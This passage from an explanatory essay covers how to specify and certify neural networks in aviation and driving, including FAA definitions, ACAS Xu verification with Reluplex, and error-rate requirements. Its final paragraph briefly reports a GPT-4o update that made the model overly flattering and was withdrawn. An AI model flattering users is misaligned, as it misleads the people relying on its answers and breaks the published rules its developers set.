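The data also leave gaps between examples, and here the characteristics are more useful together than separately. Let $f(x)$ be the altitude the network recommends at weight $x$, and $g(x)$ the correct one. Suppose the network is within $\varepsilon$ of the correct altitude at every example, and no weight is further than $h$ from an example. If the network's output changes by at most $K$ feet per tonne and the correct altitude by at most $L$ feet per tonne, then

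$$|f(x) - g(x)| \le \varepsilon + (K + L)\,h.$$

The requirements in the table give $\varepsilon = 50$, $K = 600$ and $h = 0.1$. If $L$ is 500, the network's error cannot exceed $50 + 1{,}100 \times 0.1 = 160$ feet, even at weights nobody has tested.

A specification needs to support this kind of guarantee, but the guarantee depends on knowing $L$, which comes from an understanding of how aircraft fly. The number of examples needed also grows very quickly with the number of inputs. Covering 30 tonnes in steps of 0.2 tonnes takes about 150 examples, but covering five inputs equally finely takes $150^5$, or about 76 billion. The method hardly works for pictures, because changing a few pixels can turn one letter on a runway sign into another.

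### Wrong answers inside the domain

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA counts a model's output as intended behaviour if the input is inside the ODD and as unintended behaviour otherwise. If the altitude network recommends 20,000 feet for a 65-tonne aircraft that should be at 30,000, the recommendation is still intended behaviour because the weight is inside the ODD. If the network recommends a good altitude for an 82-tonne aircraft, that is unintended behaviour because the weight is outside the ODD.

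A more charitable reading is that "intended" describes the conditions in which the designers meant to use the network, while precision and expected error describe whether its answers are right. The FAA presumably doesn't mean that anyone wanted the first answer. On this reading, the bad recommendation still counts against the network, but as an error.

Calling it an error matters because engineers usually assess errors statistically. If the network is off by 10,000 feet on ten flights in every million, those flights add only 0.1 feet to its average error, so it could easily meet the requirement in the table. Such rare, large errors may be acceptable in advice that a pilot can ignore, but they would not be in a system that steers the aircraft.

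Other people in aviation use the term differently. Cofer (2023), in slides about a collision-avoidance network, lists its failure to turn away from an oncoming aircraft as "unintended behavior". The network was doing the job it was built for, and the behaviour was unintended because it was wrong. The Air Current, a trade publication, defines development assurance as confidence that a system performs its intended function and is free of "unacceptable unintended behavior". For conventional software, such behaviour includes anything harmful that the requirements don't specify, under any conditions.

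The difference could cause problems if an applicant used one definition to answer a question based on the other. Under the reported FAA definition, a team could eliminate unintended behaviour by adding a filter that rejects every input outside the ODD, but that filter would not help with the 65-tonne aircraft.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Research that the FAA supports offers a clearer definition. The FAA has worked with NASA and industry on the *Overarching Properties*, three properties that a product must have to count as safe. They could become an alternative to prescriptive standards such as DO-178C for products that those standards don't suit. In the definitions that Paul and colleagues use, the properties are:

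- intent: the behaviour that the developers have defined is correct and complete compared with the behaviour that people want
- correctness: the product does what the developers have defined, under foreseeable operating conditions
- innocuity: any part of the product that the defined behaviour doesn't require has no unacceptable impact.

The cabin door program unlocks the door only if the wheels carry weight and the parking brake is on. People want a door that stays shut in flight and opens when passengers need to get out. The rule fails on intent because after an emergency landing, passengers may need to leave before anyone has set the brake. The program would fail on correctness if it ignored the brake, and on innocuity if it contained leftover test code that switched off the cabin lights whenever the door opened.

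Under this scheme, a wrong answer inside the ODD is a failure of correctness if the developers have defined the right answer somewhere. The definition of intent compares the defined behaviour with what people want, so the defined behaviour can itself be wrong. A dataset could help define the behaviour, but it couldn't be the final authority on what is intended.

An applicant argues for each property from a set of premises and supplies evidence for each premise. The applicant proposes what to show and the regulator decides whether it is enough, whereas DO-178C prescribes the objectives. The FAA describes innocuity as the largest challenge for AI. Nobody can separate the weights in a network that are needed to meet the requirements from those that aren't.

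### A network that steers along the runway

Paul and colleagues tried to overcome this with their hypothetical Level A system, which keeps an aircraft on the centreline after touchdown. The FAA sponsored their July 2026 report, but it is not FAA policy.

They built the example around a network and data that other researchers had already published. The data came from a flight simulator, in which a Cessna moved along a single runway in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and under cloud. The researchers reduced each picture to 8 × 16 grey pixels. From these 128 numbers, the network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and the angle it is pointing. It learned from 179,327 images.

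Paul and colleagues represent intended behaviour by written requirements. Their argument for intent requires showing that the requirements are correct, complete and verifiable, and that nobody will use the network for anything beyond what its customers want. Because they follow the FAA in comparing the learned algorithm to low-level requirements, the argument also requires showing that the training data suit the foreseeable operating conditions and contain no incorrect or malicious examples.

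They give an example of a requirement at each level. The system must compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway centreline during approach and landing. Under the high-level requirement, the network must do the same when it receives an image that has passed through an input filter. Under the low-level requirement, the training data must include all known input variations that can affect the output, except deliberate attacks. The low-level requirement therefore describes what the data must contain rather than what the network must do.

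None of the three requirements gives a tolerance, so a network that is wrong by 20 degrees has still met the requirement to compute an angle. The network that Paul and colleagues chose had an error score (the squared errors in position and angle, averaged and combined) between 2.7 and 3.7 on test images from the three daytime conditions, but 15.7 at night. Without a tolerance, nobody can say whether 15.7 is good enough. The requirements are only illustrations, and Paul and colleagues say that judging the quality of the low-level one is outside their scope. A real project would need to add numerical limits before anyone could use the requirements to reject a network.

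Evidence of correctness must come from two separate datasets. Developers use one to build the network, and the people who verify it for certification use the other. The two groups must not share their data. The verifiers test the network once after training and again on the aircraft's computer or a suitable substitute.

For innocuity, Paul and colleagues give up on dividing the network into required and unrequired parts. Engineers instead list every way the component could contribute to a hazard, then write a requirement to deal with each one, either for the network or for equipment that uses its output. They regard an occasional wrong answer to an ordinary image as "acceptable" behaviour for an AI model, because no model is always right, but still classify it as a failure if it could lead to a failure of the larger system. Whether an error counts as a failure therefore depends on the safety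 assessment, and an error that is small on average can still count.

Paul and colleagues require the flight management system to announce a failure when all three networks disagree. They rate both incorrect steering and a complete loss of steering as catastrophic. If the system stops steering whenever it announces a failure, the announcement helps only if a pilot or other equipment can take over, and in one of their two scenarios no human is available.

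They also leave open how to measure the probability that a network fails. Suppose the system may steer wrongly at most once in a billion landings, and does so whenever two of the three networks make the same mistake. If each network makes that mistake independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least two do is about $3p^2$, so

$$3p^2 \le 10^{-9} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \le 1.8 \times 10^{-5}.$$

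Each network could then make the mistake at most about once in 55,000 landings. To be 95% confident of this from testing alone, engineers would need about 164,000 landings without the mistake. Networks trained on similar pictures are unlikely to fail independently, so the real requirement would be stricter.

The report shows what a certifier would need to believe, but it doesn't supply the evidence. Paul and colleagues' argument for innocuity depends on proving that a list of failures is complete, which they acknowledge is hard. They also don't yet know how best to define the images that the input filter should reject, or how to test efficiently whether a dataset represents complex operating conditions.

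### The green light that looked blue

A smaller project produced some evidence of what can go wrong. In *ML meets aerospace* (2024), Luettig, Akhiat and Daw applied the Overarching Properties to a prototype that identifies the colour of LEDs connected to an aircraft's computer. The prototype passes a range of currents through each LED and measures the voltage, and a network classifies the resulting curve as red, green, blue or yellow. The same approach could be used for cabin lighting at Level D and emergency lighting at Level A.

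The team defined the desired behaviour as identifying the colour with at most one error in a million. It measured 20 LEDs of each colour 20 times, which gave 1,600 curves, and the network classified all of them correctly. To establish the error rate with 95% confidence, the team would need about three million independent measurements without an error.

The network did badly on anything unfamiliar. It has to choose one of the four colours, so it was wrong every time the team connected a motor or left the socket empty, usually with almost 100% confidence. On LEDs that the team had artificially aged, it got 83.3% right. The team therefore added a second network, which learns to reproduce normal curves and signals an anomaly when it reproduces one badly. This network detected the motors and the empty sockets.

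A different type of green LED had a curve resembling that of a blue one. The first network classified it as blue, and the second found nothing unusual because the curve was normal for a blue LED. Under the FAA's reported definition, whether this was unintended behaviour depends on whether the ODD includes that type of LED. Under the Overarching Properties, the desired behaviour was to identify the LED's colour correctly, and the system failed to do so.

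Luettig and colleagues treat the data as the low-level requirements, but find that a gap remains between the requirements and what the network does. In their argument for the Level A version, they marked the points where a doubt could defeat it. They could not show that their list of operating conditions was complete or that the data represented those conditions. They also had no measure of how much testing was enough, and could not be sure they had thought of every source of unintended behaviour.

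The green LED shows that these doubts are practical. The team had listed the factors that might affect the measurements and collected extra data on two of them, cable length and temperature. They found the odd LED in the temperature data, although it had nothing to do with temperature. If two colours can produce the same curve, the developers would have to add another measurement or restrict which LEDs a mechanic may install.

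## Can a network be specified independently of its training data?

Luettig and colleagues could call their network's answer wrong because they knew, independently of the network, that the LED was green. Engineers can write down nearly every right answer in advance for some tasks, but for others they can write only a few rules, or a limit on how often the network may be wrong.

### Networks that replace a table

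ACAS Xu advises drones on how to turn to avoid other aircraft. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the system's developers had stored this advice in a table based on a mathematical model that weighs the risk of a collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. The table needs more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained neural networks that replace it and need less than 3 megabytes.

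The advice depends on seven quantities. Two of them, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which of 45 small networks is used. That network receives the other five: the distance $\rho$ and direction $\theta$ to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading $\psi$ relative to the drone's, and the two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

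The table is a good standard for these networks because it came from the model of encounters and would be the same if nobody had trained a network. (The Recommended Cruise Level network also replaced something with known answers.) But the table lists only a finite number of states, and the networks also give advice for the states in between. Katz and colleagues note that the networks can sometimes do better than the table because their output varies continuously. Judging that requires a standard that applies to both, such as how many simulated encounters end in a collision.

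Engineers also wrote rules for ACAS Xu that don't mention the table, and Katz and colleagues checked ten of them. One applies when another aircraft is close ahead and flying towards the drone. With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, it is

$$
\begin{aligned}
&1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad |\theta| \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960\\
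&\Rightarrow\quad y_{\text{clear}} > \min(y_{\text{weak left}},\, y_{\text{weak right}},\, y_{\text{strong left}},\, y_{\text{strong right}}).
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $v_{\text{own}}$ and $v_{\text{int}}$ are the speeds of the drone and the other aircraft, and each $y$ is a score. The two aircraft are closing at at least 1,940 feet per second, so they would meet in less than a second. The rule is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

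The rule applies to 42 of the 45 networks. The other three handle cases where the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another minute, so no turn may be needed. An engineer who understands flying can write down the rule and its exceptions without looking at any training examples. The rule covers infinitely many states, and a network can violate it.

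### Proving a rule for every state

Testers can't try infinitely many states, so Katz and colleagues wrote a program called Reluplex that searches for a state in which the network breaks the rule. If the program shows that none exists, it has proved that the network follows the rule.

Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, which are on when their total is positive and off otherwise, so a simple search would consider up to $2^{300}$ combinations. Reluplex avoids most of them by calculating limits on each neuron's total. Suppose a neuron computes $x_1 - x_2$, and the rule restricts $x_1$ to between 3 and 5 and $x_2$ to between 0 and 2. The total must lie between 1 and 5, so the neuron is always on and the program can ignore the case where it is off. Katz and colleagues found that after the program had tried both cases for about 10% of the neurons, limits like these often determined whether each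 of the others was on or off.

| Rule | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Never "clear" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching | 42 | Proved for all |
| Never "clear" when a slower aircraft is close ahead and flying away | 42 | Proved for all |
| Score for "clear" stays below a limit when a much slower aircraft is far away | 45 | Proved for 41; out of time on 4 |
| "Clear" never has the worst score in that situation | 36 | Proved for 1; broken by 35 |
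| No strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | Out of time |
| Only "clear" or "weak left" after "weak left", when vertical separation is large | 1 | Broken |
| Four other rules | 1 each | Proved |

The researchers responded differently to the two broken rules. After "weak left" advice, the program found a state in which the network's advice differed from the table's, and they planned to retrain the network. But when 35 networks gave "clear" the worst score for a distant aircraft, they accepted this because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. That is a good reason only if the table has the same bias, in which case the rule was bad and they were right to drop it. Otherwise, they excused a fault in the networks.

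The ten rules also leave much of the network's behavior unspecified. A network that always advised "weak left" would satisfy the formula above but break some of the other rules. And none of the ten requires that the drone avoid a collision if it follows the advice. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with earlier work on the table that identified regions where no collision can occur.

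### What verification tools can handle now

Verification tools have improved a lot since 2017. The original ACAS Xu checks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. An annual competition for these tools still includes the ACAS Xu rules, as 186 separate checks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that tools now get 116 seconds for each. That year's winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 checks across the main set of problems, proving the rule in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in the rest.

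*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools and 3,373 checks in the main set. α,β-CROWN won again. Second place went to vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University made in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. The competition's networks range from about a hundred parameters to 138 million, compared with about 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network.

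VGG16, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, but that number is a little misleading as a guide to how hard the network is to verify. Some of the VGG16 checks test only whether changing a single pixel in a particular picture can change the answer. A small network with a rule that covers a wide range of states can be harder to verify than a large network with a rule about one picture.

In 2025, three of the seven tools that finished gave some wrong results or failed to supply a valid counterexample, one of them 55 times. An aircraft manufacturer would have to qualify such a tool, as it would a compiler, before relying on its results without checking them. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that broke a rule on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded differently. EASA asks teams to retest a network after they convert it for the aircraft's computer,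 and a team that proves the network follows a rule should presumably prove it for the converted version too.

Engineers can write rules for some networks even when nobody has a table of right answers. The networks that Collins Aerospace contributed to the competition estimate a mechanical component's remaining life from sensor readings taken during flight. Collins proposed three kinds of rule for them. The estimate must stay within an expected range when the readings are within certain ranges, move in the right direction when certain readings rise or fall, and not change much when a few readings change slightly. Someone who understands how components wear out can write the first kind without any data. Collins applied the other two around points drawn at random from a test set, so those rules cover only inputs near those points.

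### Rules for a pedestrian detector

The ACAS Xu rules are easy to write because each of a network's five inputs measures something that engineers have a name for. The inputs to a pedestrian detector are the colours of pixels, and no one pixel has anything to do with pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki therefore propose writing whatever can be written, even if it doesn't settle every case. For a detector $F$ that answers yes or no about an object $I$, they suggest conditions of two kinds:

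$$C_{\text{suf}}(I) \Rightarrow F(I) = \text{yes}, \qquad\qquad F(I) = \text{yes} \Rightarrow C_{\text{nec}}(I).$$

Any object that meets the sufficient condition $C_{\text{suf}}$, which is to be a standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, counts as a pedestrian. Any object that fails the necessary condition $C_{\text{nec}}$, which is to be less than 8 feet tall, does not.

Many objects meet the necessary condition but not the sufficient one. A person in a wheelchair is under 8 feet tall but isn't standing, so the conditions allow a detector to classify them either way, and the same is true of a dustbin. A detector that classified everything under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian would satisfy both conditions, and so would one that never classified a person in a wheelchair as a pedestrian. The sufficient condition also isn't quite right, since a mannequin in a shop window meets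 it. Salay and Czarnecki suggest adding rules about context, for example that a pedestrian can't be inside a shop window.

Even a weak condition can be useful in a car. If the detector has low confidence in its classification of an object, the car can fall back on the height rule and treat anything under 8 feet as a pedestrian. It would then slow down for some dustbins, but also for the wheelchair.

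Another kind of rule states which changes should make no difference. If $g$ is a function that alters a picture, such as by moving everything one pixel to the right or adding snow, then $F$ is *invariant* to $g$ if

$$F(g(I)) = F(I) \quad \text{for every picture } I.$$

Testers can apply this rule without knowing the right answer for $I$. They only need to check that the detector's output is the same before and after the change. But a detector that outputs yes for every picture also passes, so engineers need other rules as well.

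Taken literally, the rule that small changes to a picture never change the detector's answer is also too strong. Suppose a pedestrian stands 200 pixels from the right-hand edge. If moving the picture by one pixel never changes the answer, then moving it 200 times doesn't either, and the detector must still report the pedestrian after she has left the picture. Similarly, if adding a little fog never changes the answer, the detector must still report her when the fog hides her completely. The rule needs a limit. The obvious one is that the pedestrian must still be visible, but applying it requires a definition of "pedestrian", which engineers were trying to avoid.

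In *If a human can see it, so should your system*, Hu, Marsso, Czarnecki, Salay and colleagues (2022) require that if a change to a picture doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the network's either. They ran experiments with human participants to find how far each kind of change can go before it affects people's decisions, and then found weaknesses in existing image classifiers that other methods had missed.

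For example, suppose people spot pedestrians equally well until fog has removed 60% of a picture's contrast. A detector that gets noticeably worse at 40% then fails the requirement, whatever its training set contained. The standard comes from the participants' eyesight, which is a better source than the training data because it doesn't have the same gaps. But human eyesight has its own weaknesses, so it would be a poor standard for a system meant to see better than a driver at night.

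### Testing rules taken from the law

Engineers can sometimes take rules for a network from the law. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) gives seven rules, based on Virginia's driving code, for a network that drives a simulated car using camera images. One section of the code forbids following another vehicle too closely. The researchers turned this into the rule that the network must not accelerate if a vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead in the same lane.

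The rule is deliberately weaker than the law. The legal distance is always more than 10 metres, and a driver who gets too close may need to brake as well as stop accelerating. A network can therefore satisfy the rule and still drive illegally, but any network that breaks the rule also breaks the law. This is a sensible way to write a partial specification because engineers can trust every failure it reveals.

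To test the rule, the researchers needed many pictures of a vehicle less than 10 metres ahead. They labelled the training images, picked out those that fitted the description, and used them to adapt an existing image generator. The generator then produced 1,000 new pictures for each rule, and they checked what the network did with each one. They repeated the process ten times.

They applied the same method to a classifier of handwritten digits and to one that detects glasses in photographs of faces. They tested 19 rules across the three networks and found failures for 17. According to automatic classifiers, the generated pictures fitted their descriptions 91.9% of the time. The researchers also checked samples of the failures by eye for the rules that networks broke most often. They estimated that false alarms, in which the picture didn't fit the description, made up less than 11.5% of the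 tests for any rule.

One of the driving rules was that the network must slow down if a red or yellow light controls its lane. The network broke this rule very often, but in the failures that the researchers examined, the light was a long way down the road. They suggest that a developer might change the rule to cover only lights within 25 metres. As with ACAS Xu, the problem may have been in the rule rather than the network.

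The other rule was that the network must accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. The researchers examined 30 failures, and all were false alarms because the generator had put a vehicle too close. They adapted the generator again without pictures of vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead, and then found only one failure in 1,000 tests, which was also a false alarm.

They also tested three classifiers trained on ImageNet against four rules about animals. One rule required the classifier to label an animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs as some kind of bird. The classifiers passed between 93.7% and 99.5% of the tests, compared with about 86% accuracy on the usual ImageNet test, which requires the exact species or type. Some of the failures were understandable, since a classifier shown a moth on a daisy might answer "daisy". Others were plain mistakes, such as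 labelling a six-legged insect as a tick.

The test pictures depend on the training data, even though the rules don't. The driving pictures came from a generator adapted to images of a single simulated town. If it never rained there, the generator would probably produce few wet roads, and the network could pass every test without anyone learning how it drives in the rain. The rules would still apply on wet roads, so an engineer with pictures of wet roads could use them to find any problem.

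### Which pictures does a rule cover?

Engineers can test a rule about a pedestrian detector on whatever pictures are available, but to prove it they must state exactly which pictures it covers. They want it to cover realistic pictures. Most possible combinations of pixels look like television static, and it doesn't matter how the detector classifies those. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out that there is usually no precise definition of the inputs a network will encounter in use.

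The usual substitute is a set of small regions, one around each training example. For an example $\hat{x}$, the rule is that the output must stay nearly the same for every input close to it:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\| \le \epsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \|f(x) - f(\hat{x})\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the size of the region and $\delta$ is the largest change in output that the engineers will accept. For a classifier, they usually require the correct label throughout the region. Many of the competition's image problems take this form, though they use examples from a test set.

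A proof of this kind covers an enormous number of untested pictures. One of the competition's problems uses colour photographs 32 pixels square, each made of $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ numbers from 0 to 255. Each number can change by at most 1, so every region contains up to $3^{3072}$ pictures, a number greater than $10^{1465}$.

The images in the region would all look like the same photograph to a person, though. If the camera moves slightly or a cloud passes in front of the sun, many pixels change by more than 1 and the new picture falls outside the region. Another problem in the competition does deal with camera movement, but Kaulen and colleagues give a hundredth of a millimetre as an example of the distances involved.

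This also makes the specification depend on the training data, because the examples determine where the regions are and the labels determine the right answers inside them. If an annotator has labelled a cyclist as a road sign, a successful proof guarantees that the network will make the same mistake on more than $10^{1465}$ nearly identical images. Because the regions are small, the specification also has any gaps that the examples have, such as missing night scenes.

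Researchers can make a specification less dependent on the examples by describing a scene with a few meaningful numbers. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark based on a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. The benchmark's developers attached an image generator to the front of the network. The combined network takes as input the aircraft's distance from the centreline, the direction it is pointing, and two numbers that represent other changes in the scene. Engineers can then write a rule that covers every position between, say, 5 metres left and 5 metres right of the centreline, much as they did for ACAS Xu.

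This is an improvement because the rule is about the aircraft's position. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so it leaves out puddles if the generator can't draw them. The generator is itself a network that learned from examples.

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that there is no reason to require any particular behaviour for inputs that a network should never encounter. This is reasonable for inputs such as static, but people are bad at predicting what a network will encounter. Luettig and colleagues' LED network was sometimes connected to a motor, and a specification limited to realistic LED curves would not have covered that case. For safety, engineers also need a rule for inputs that the other rules don't cover, such as having the system report that it can't give an answer.

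### Requirements on the error rate

Engineers can require a network to miss very few stop signs even if they can't define a stop sign in pixels. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a University of York method for arguing that a learned component is safe, uses requirements of this kind. For example, Paterson and colleagues required their detector to find the stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres of it. A team can write such a requirement before collecting any data, and people can judge whether each sign is there.

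The team still needs data to check the network, as it would for a bought-in component. If the network misses none of $n$ signs in independent trials under the conditions in which the car will drive, the team can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about $3/n$. This limit is about 1% after 300 signs and 0.1% after 3,000. It rises to about $4.7/n$ with one miss and $6.3/n$ with two, so a team that has to show a rate below 1% would then need roughly 470 or 630 signs instead of 300.

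This kind of evidence is much weaker than a proof when failures are rare. Katz and colleagues mention that earlier certification work on collision avoidance included 1.5 million simulated encounters. If none of them had gone wrong, the limit would be about two failures per million encounters. But suppose a network gives bad advice only in a situation that comes up once in ten million encounters. The chance that it would get through all 1.5 million tests is

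$$(1 - 10^{-7})^{1{,}500{,}000} \approx 0.86.$$

A tool like Reluplex could find the bad advice no matter how rarely the situation arises, provided somebody has written a rule that covers that situation and the tool finishes in time.

A limit on the error rate also does not determine which cases the network gets wrong. For example, two detectors might each receive 100 frames on the approach to each of 20 stop signs. The first misses the sign in 5 scattered frames on every approach. The second detects 19 signs in every frame and misses the last one in all 100. Both are right in 95% of the 2,000 frames, but only the second would cause the car to drive past a stop sign. Paterson and colleagues' requirement covers any stop sign on the car's path, so it rules out the second detector if engineers apply the 95% to each sign separately. If they average over all the frames, both detectors pass.

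An average can also hide poor results on a whole group of signs, such as faded ones, so a team may set a separate limit for each condition. With ten conditions, the team would need about 300 signs in each, or 3,000 altogether, to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate in any one condition is below 1%. But if the ten tests are independent, the chance that at least one limit is wrong could be as high as $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$. To be 95% confident about all ten together, the team would need about 530 signs in each condition.

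A single mistake doesn't break a limit on the error rate, however finely a team divides the conditions. If a car drives past a stop sign and hits someone, an investigator can say that the car broke the law and that the network was wrong about the sign. But she can't say that the network failed a requirement to miss at most 1% of signs, because the requirement may have allowed this miss. Under the ACAS Xu rules, by contrast, one bad answer shows that the network doesn't meet its specification. So engineers who set an error rate still need requirements for the whole car that determine what happens when the network misses a sign.

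### Published rules for language models

The developers of general-purpose language models also publish documents about how the models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Nobody can list the right answer to every request, so these documents combine a few firm prohibitions with principles that people have to interpret. A model can still violate them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering, although the Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy. Users could recognise the fault from the model's replies without knowing what data had caused it. The documents are therefore partial behavioural specifications, even though developers may also use them in training. They are not design descriptions, because they do not describe the model's internal parts or what those parts are for.
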